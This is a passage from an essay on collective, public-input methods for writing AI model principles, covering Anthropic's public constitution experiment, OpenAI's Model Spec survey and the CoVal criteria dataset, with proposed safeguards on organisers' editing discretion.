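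In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo raises a different objection, that principles chosen by most participants would govern the model in every conversation, including those with people who reject the principles. Caputo considers this a weakness of all democracy but thinks it might matter more in an AI system that people use privately for decisions in their daily lives.

Two of Caputo's examples of division, statements about marginalised communities and the common good, did not make it into the constitution. In both cases the cut-off protected the dissenting group, as intended. But the objection also applies to principles that nearly everyone likes. If the statements that passed had 90 per cent support on average, a typical participant would have withheld agreement from about 11 of the 113. Nearly every participant would then live under some rules they had not endorsed,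 as would all users who were never asked.

### The organisers' reply

Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the whole process as a series of subjective decisions, and they published a flowchart of the main ones along with the data, the code and their doubts about deduplication. They write that they do not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and they avoid claiming to represent the will of the American public. Some editing was also unavoidable, because a grader needs a rule for choosing between two responses, and "Never sexually harass" is not written as one.

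This disclosure is a good answer to the charge of hidden power, at least for readers of the paper. Most developers disclose much less about how they write their rules. The answer is weaker for moderation, because the organisers gave only a few examples of rejected statements and did not report a reason for each rejection.

The organisers' use of several independent editors offers limited reassurance. According to the paper's list of contributions, the project's four leaders, two from Anthropic and two from the Collective Intelligence Project, selected, merged and reworded the statements. They were independent in that they first worked separately, which guards against one person's mistakes, but they had designed the experiment together and may have shared the same assumptions.

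Openness also does not answer the objections about borrowed legitimacy and majority rule. People can know exactly how organisers edited a constitution and still have no say over whether a company uses it.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI asked members of the public to judge particular answers rather than write rules, and used their judgements to revise its existing rules, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language.

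Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants did not review, and OpenAI looked for differences between the model's rankings and the participants'.

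People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data related to human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text.

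OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher handled subtle points better, such as indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but this approach would be hard to use with many more participants.

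The proposals then went through internal review. Staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. A proposal was less likely to succeed if it affected the rules with the highest authority. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services to businesses, gives three outcomes:

| Decision | Proposal | OpenAI's reason |
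|---|---|---|
| Adopted | State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them | The existing wording was unclear |
| Deferred | Allow erotica for consenting adults | Safeguards needed more research and product work |
| Declined | Allow more political content tailored to particular people | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |

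OpenAI adopted at least one other change. In these three examples, it accepted a clarification of an existing rule and held back two more substantial changes, although many participants supported both. Holding them back may have been sensible, because participants judged each answer in isolation. For example, someone who liked a tailored political message was not asked whether a campaign should be able to send a million of them.

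The public only advised OpenAI, which made the decisions itself. OpenAI was fairly open about this, whereas the Anthropic experiment's organisers exercised much of their discretion through editing, where it is harder to notice. Neither project took its final result back to participants to check it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### Publishing the conflicts beside the edited list

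In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria from OpenAI's survey in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including many that repeat or contradict one another. The core version has up to four highly rated criteria per prompt. A language model and human reviewers made it by merging repeated criteria and leaving out those that conflicted with the ones they kept. Anyone who dislikes the core version can edit the full one differently.

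Participants had rated each criterion from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this), so the data record how much people cared, which votes on Polis do not. To score an answer with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. The contribution of criterion $j$ is

$$\bar r_j\,n_j^{1/4}$$

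where $\bar r_j$ is its average rating and $n_j$ is the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 8 from 16 people contributes 16. Participants' own criteria were rated only by their authors, so one that its author rated 8 contributes 8. If two people write the same criterion and both rate it 8, together they add as much as the criterion that 16 people rated. Repetition therefore has a strong effect on the full version, and merging removes it.

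Even so, the two versions gave similar results. In a follow-up study with 140 prompts, 982 people ranked three answers to each prompt they saw. These were the answer the first participants had ranked highest and two rewrites of it. Each version correctly predicted a person's preference between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time. When Hitzig and colleagues combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full version matched the combined order on 75 per cent of pairs and the core version on 76 per cent. The two versions agreed with each other on about 90 per cent of pairs.

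This is some of the best evidence that removing repetition and conflict may change little in practice. But the three answers to each prompt were versions of the same text, so they may not have differed much on the most disputed points. Results for the whole crowd also reveal little about minorities, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

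An edited list of criteria can still favour one side. In one of their examples, the prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion limited the answer to economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary, while others called for Islamic context and an assessment of gender equality. The core version omits the limit and the Islamic context but keeps a criterion about gender equality, which someone who wanted a purely economic answer would probably reject.

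### Ways to limit the organisers' discretion

The most direct remedy for the merged wording would have been a second vote to ratify the principles. A second round with as many votes as the first would have given each of the 75 principles about 510 votes, compared with 139 for each original statement. At 85 per cent support, the standard error would have been 1.6 percentage points. The organisers could also have asked people to vote on only the 23 merged principles, which would have taken less effort than the 38 votes participants cast on average.

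A ratification vote would need to affect the text, for example by removing any principle that fell below a threshold of support. In Collective Dialogues, the final vote did not change the text. Ratification could also favour vague principles, because few people vote against a sufficiently general one. To reduce that risk, organisers could show voters the original statements beside the merged one and ask whether it leaves out anything important. But a vote on the finished text would not reveal what the moderators had removed.

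An edit log would show how much of the result the organisers decided. The merging table is a partial log, but a complete one would list every submitted statement with its score and either the reason it was rejected or the principle it became part of. At half a minute each, recording reasons for 852 rejections would take about seven hours. The log would let other people find bad decisions, though it wouldn't correct them.

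To test how much of the result depended on the team, outside editors could merge the same 113 statements without seeing the team's work. Organisers could then keep the mergers on which both groups agreed and ask participants about the rest. The same method would work for moderation.

Rerunning the process with different choices would show which principles depended on the organisers' decisions. Huang and colleagues recommend such sensitivity analyses for future work. A researcher could use the published votes to try every combination of three cut-offs, two ways of forming opinion groups and mergers by two different teams, producing 12 constitutions. Principles that appeared in all 12 would depend little on those choices. Testing different seed statements or looser moderation would require new participants, and training a model on each version would be harder still. In their 2023 post, Huang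 and colleagues doubt that they could have trained their models without close help from the developers of Constitutional AI.

None of these remedies helps people who reject a principle that most others support. Caputo suggests that people might set the values of the AI they use, and OpenAI mentions the possibility of several default versions with different values. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback.

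The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a prototype that lets any group write its own constitution and use it to shape a model. A group with unusual values would no longer need the approval of a national sample. But the tool still collects statements on Polis and selects them by group-aware consensus (GAC), so each community would have to decide for itself how to moderate statements, where to set cut-offs and which statements to merge.
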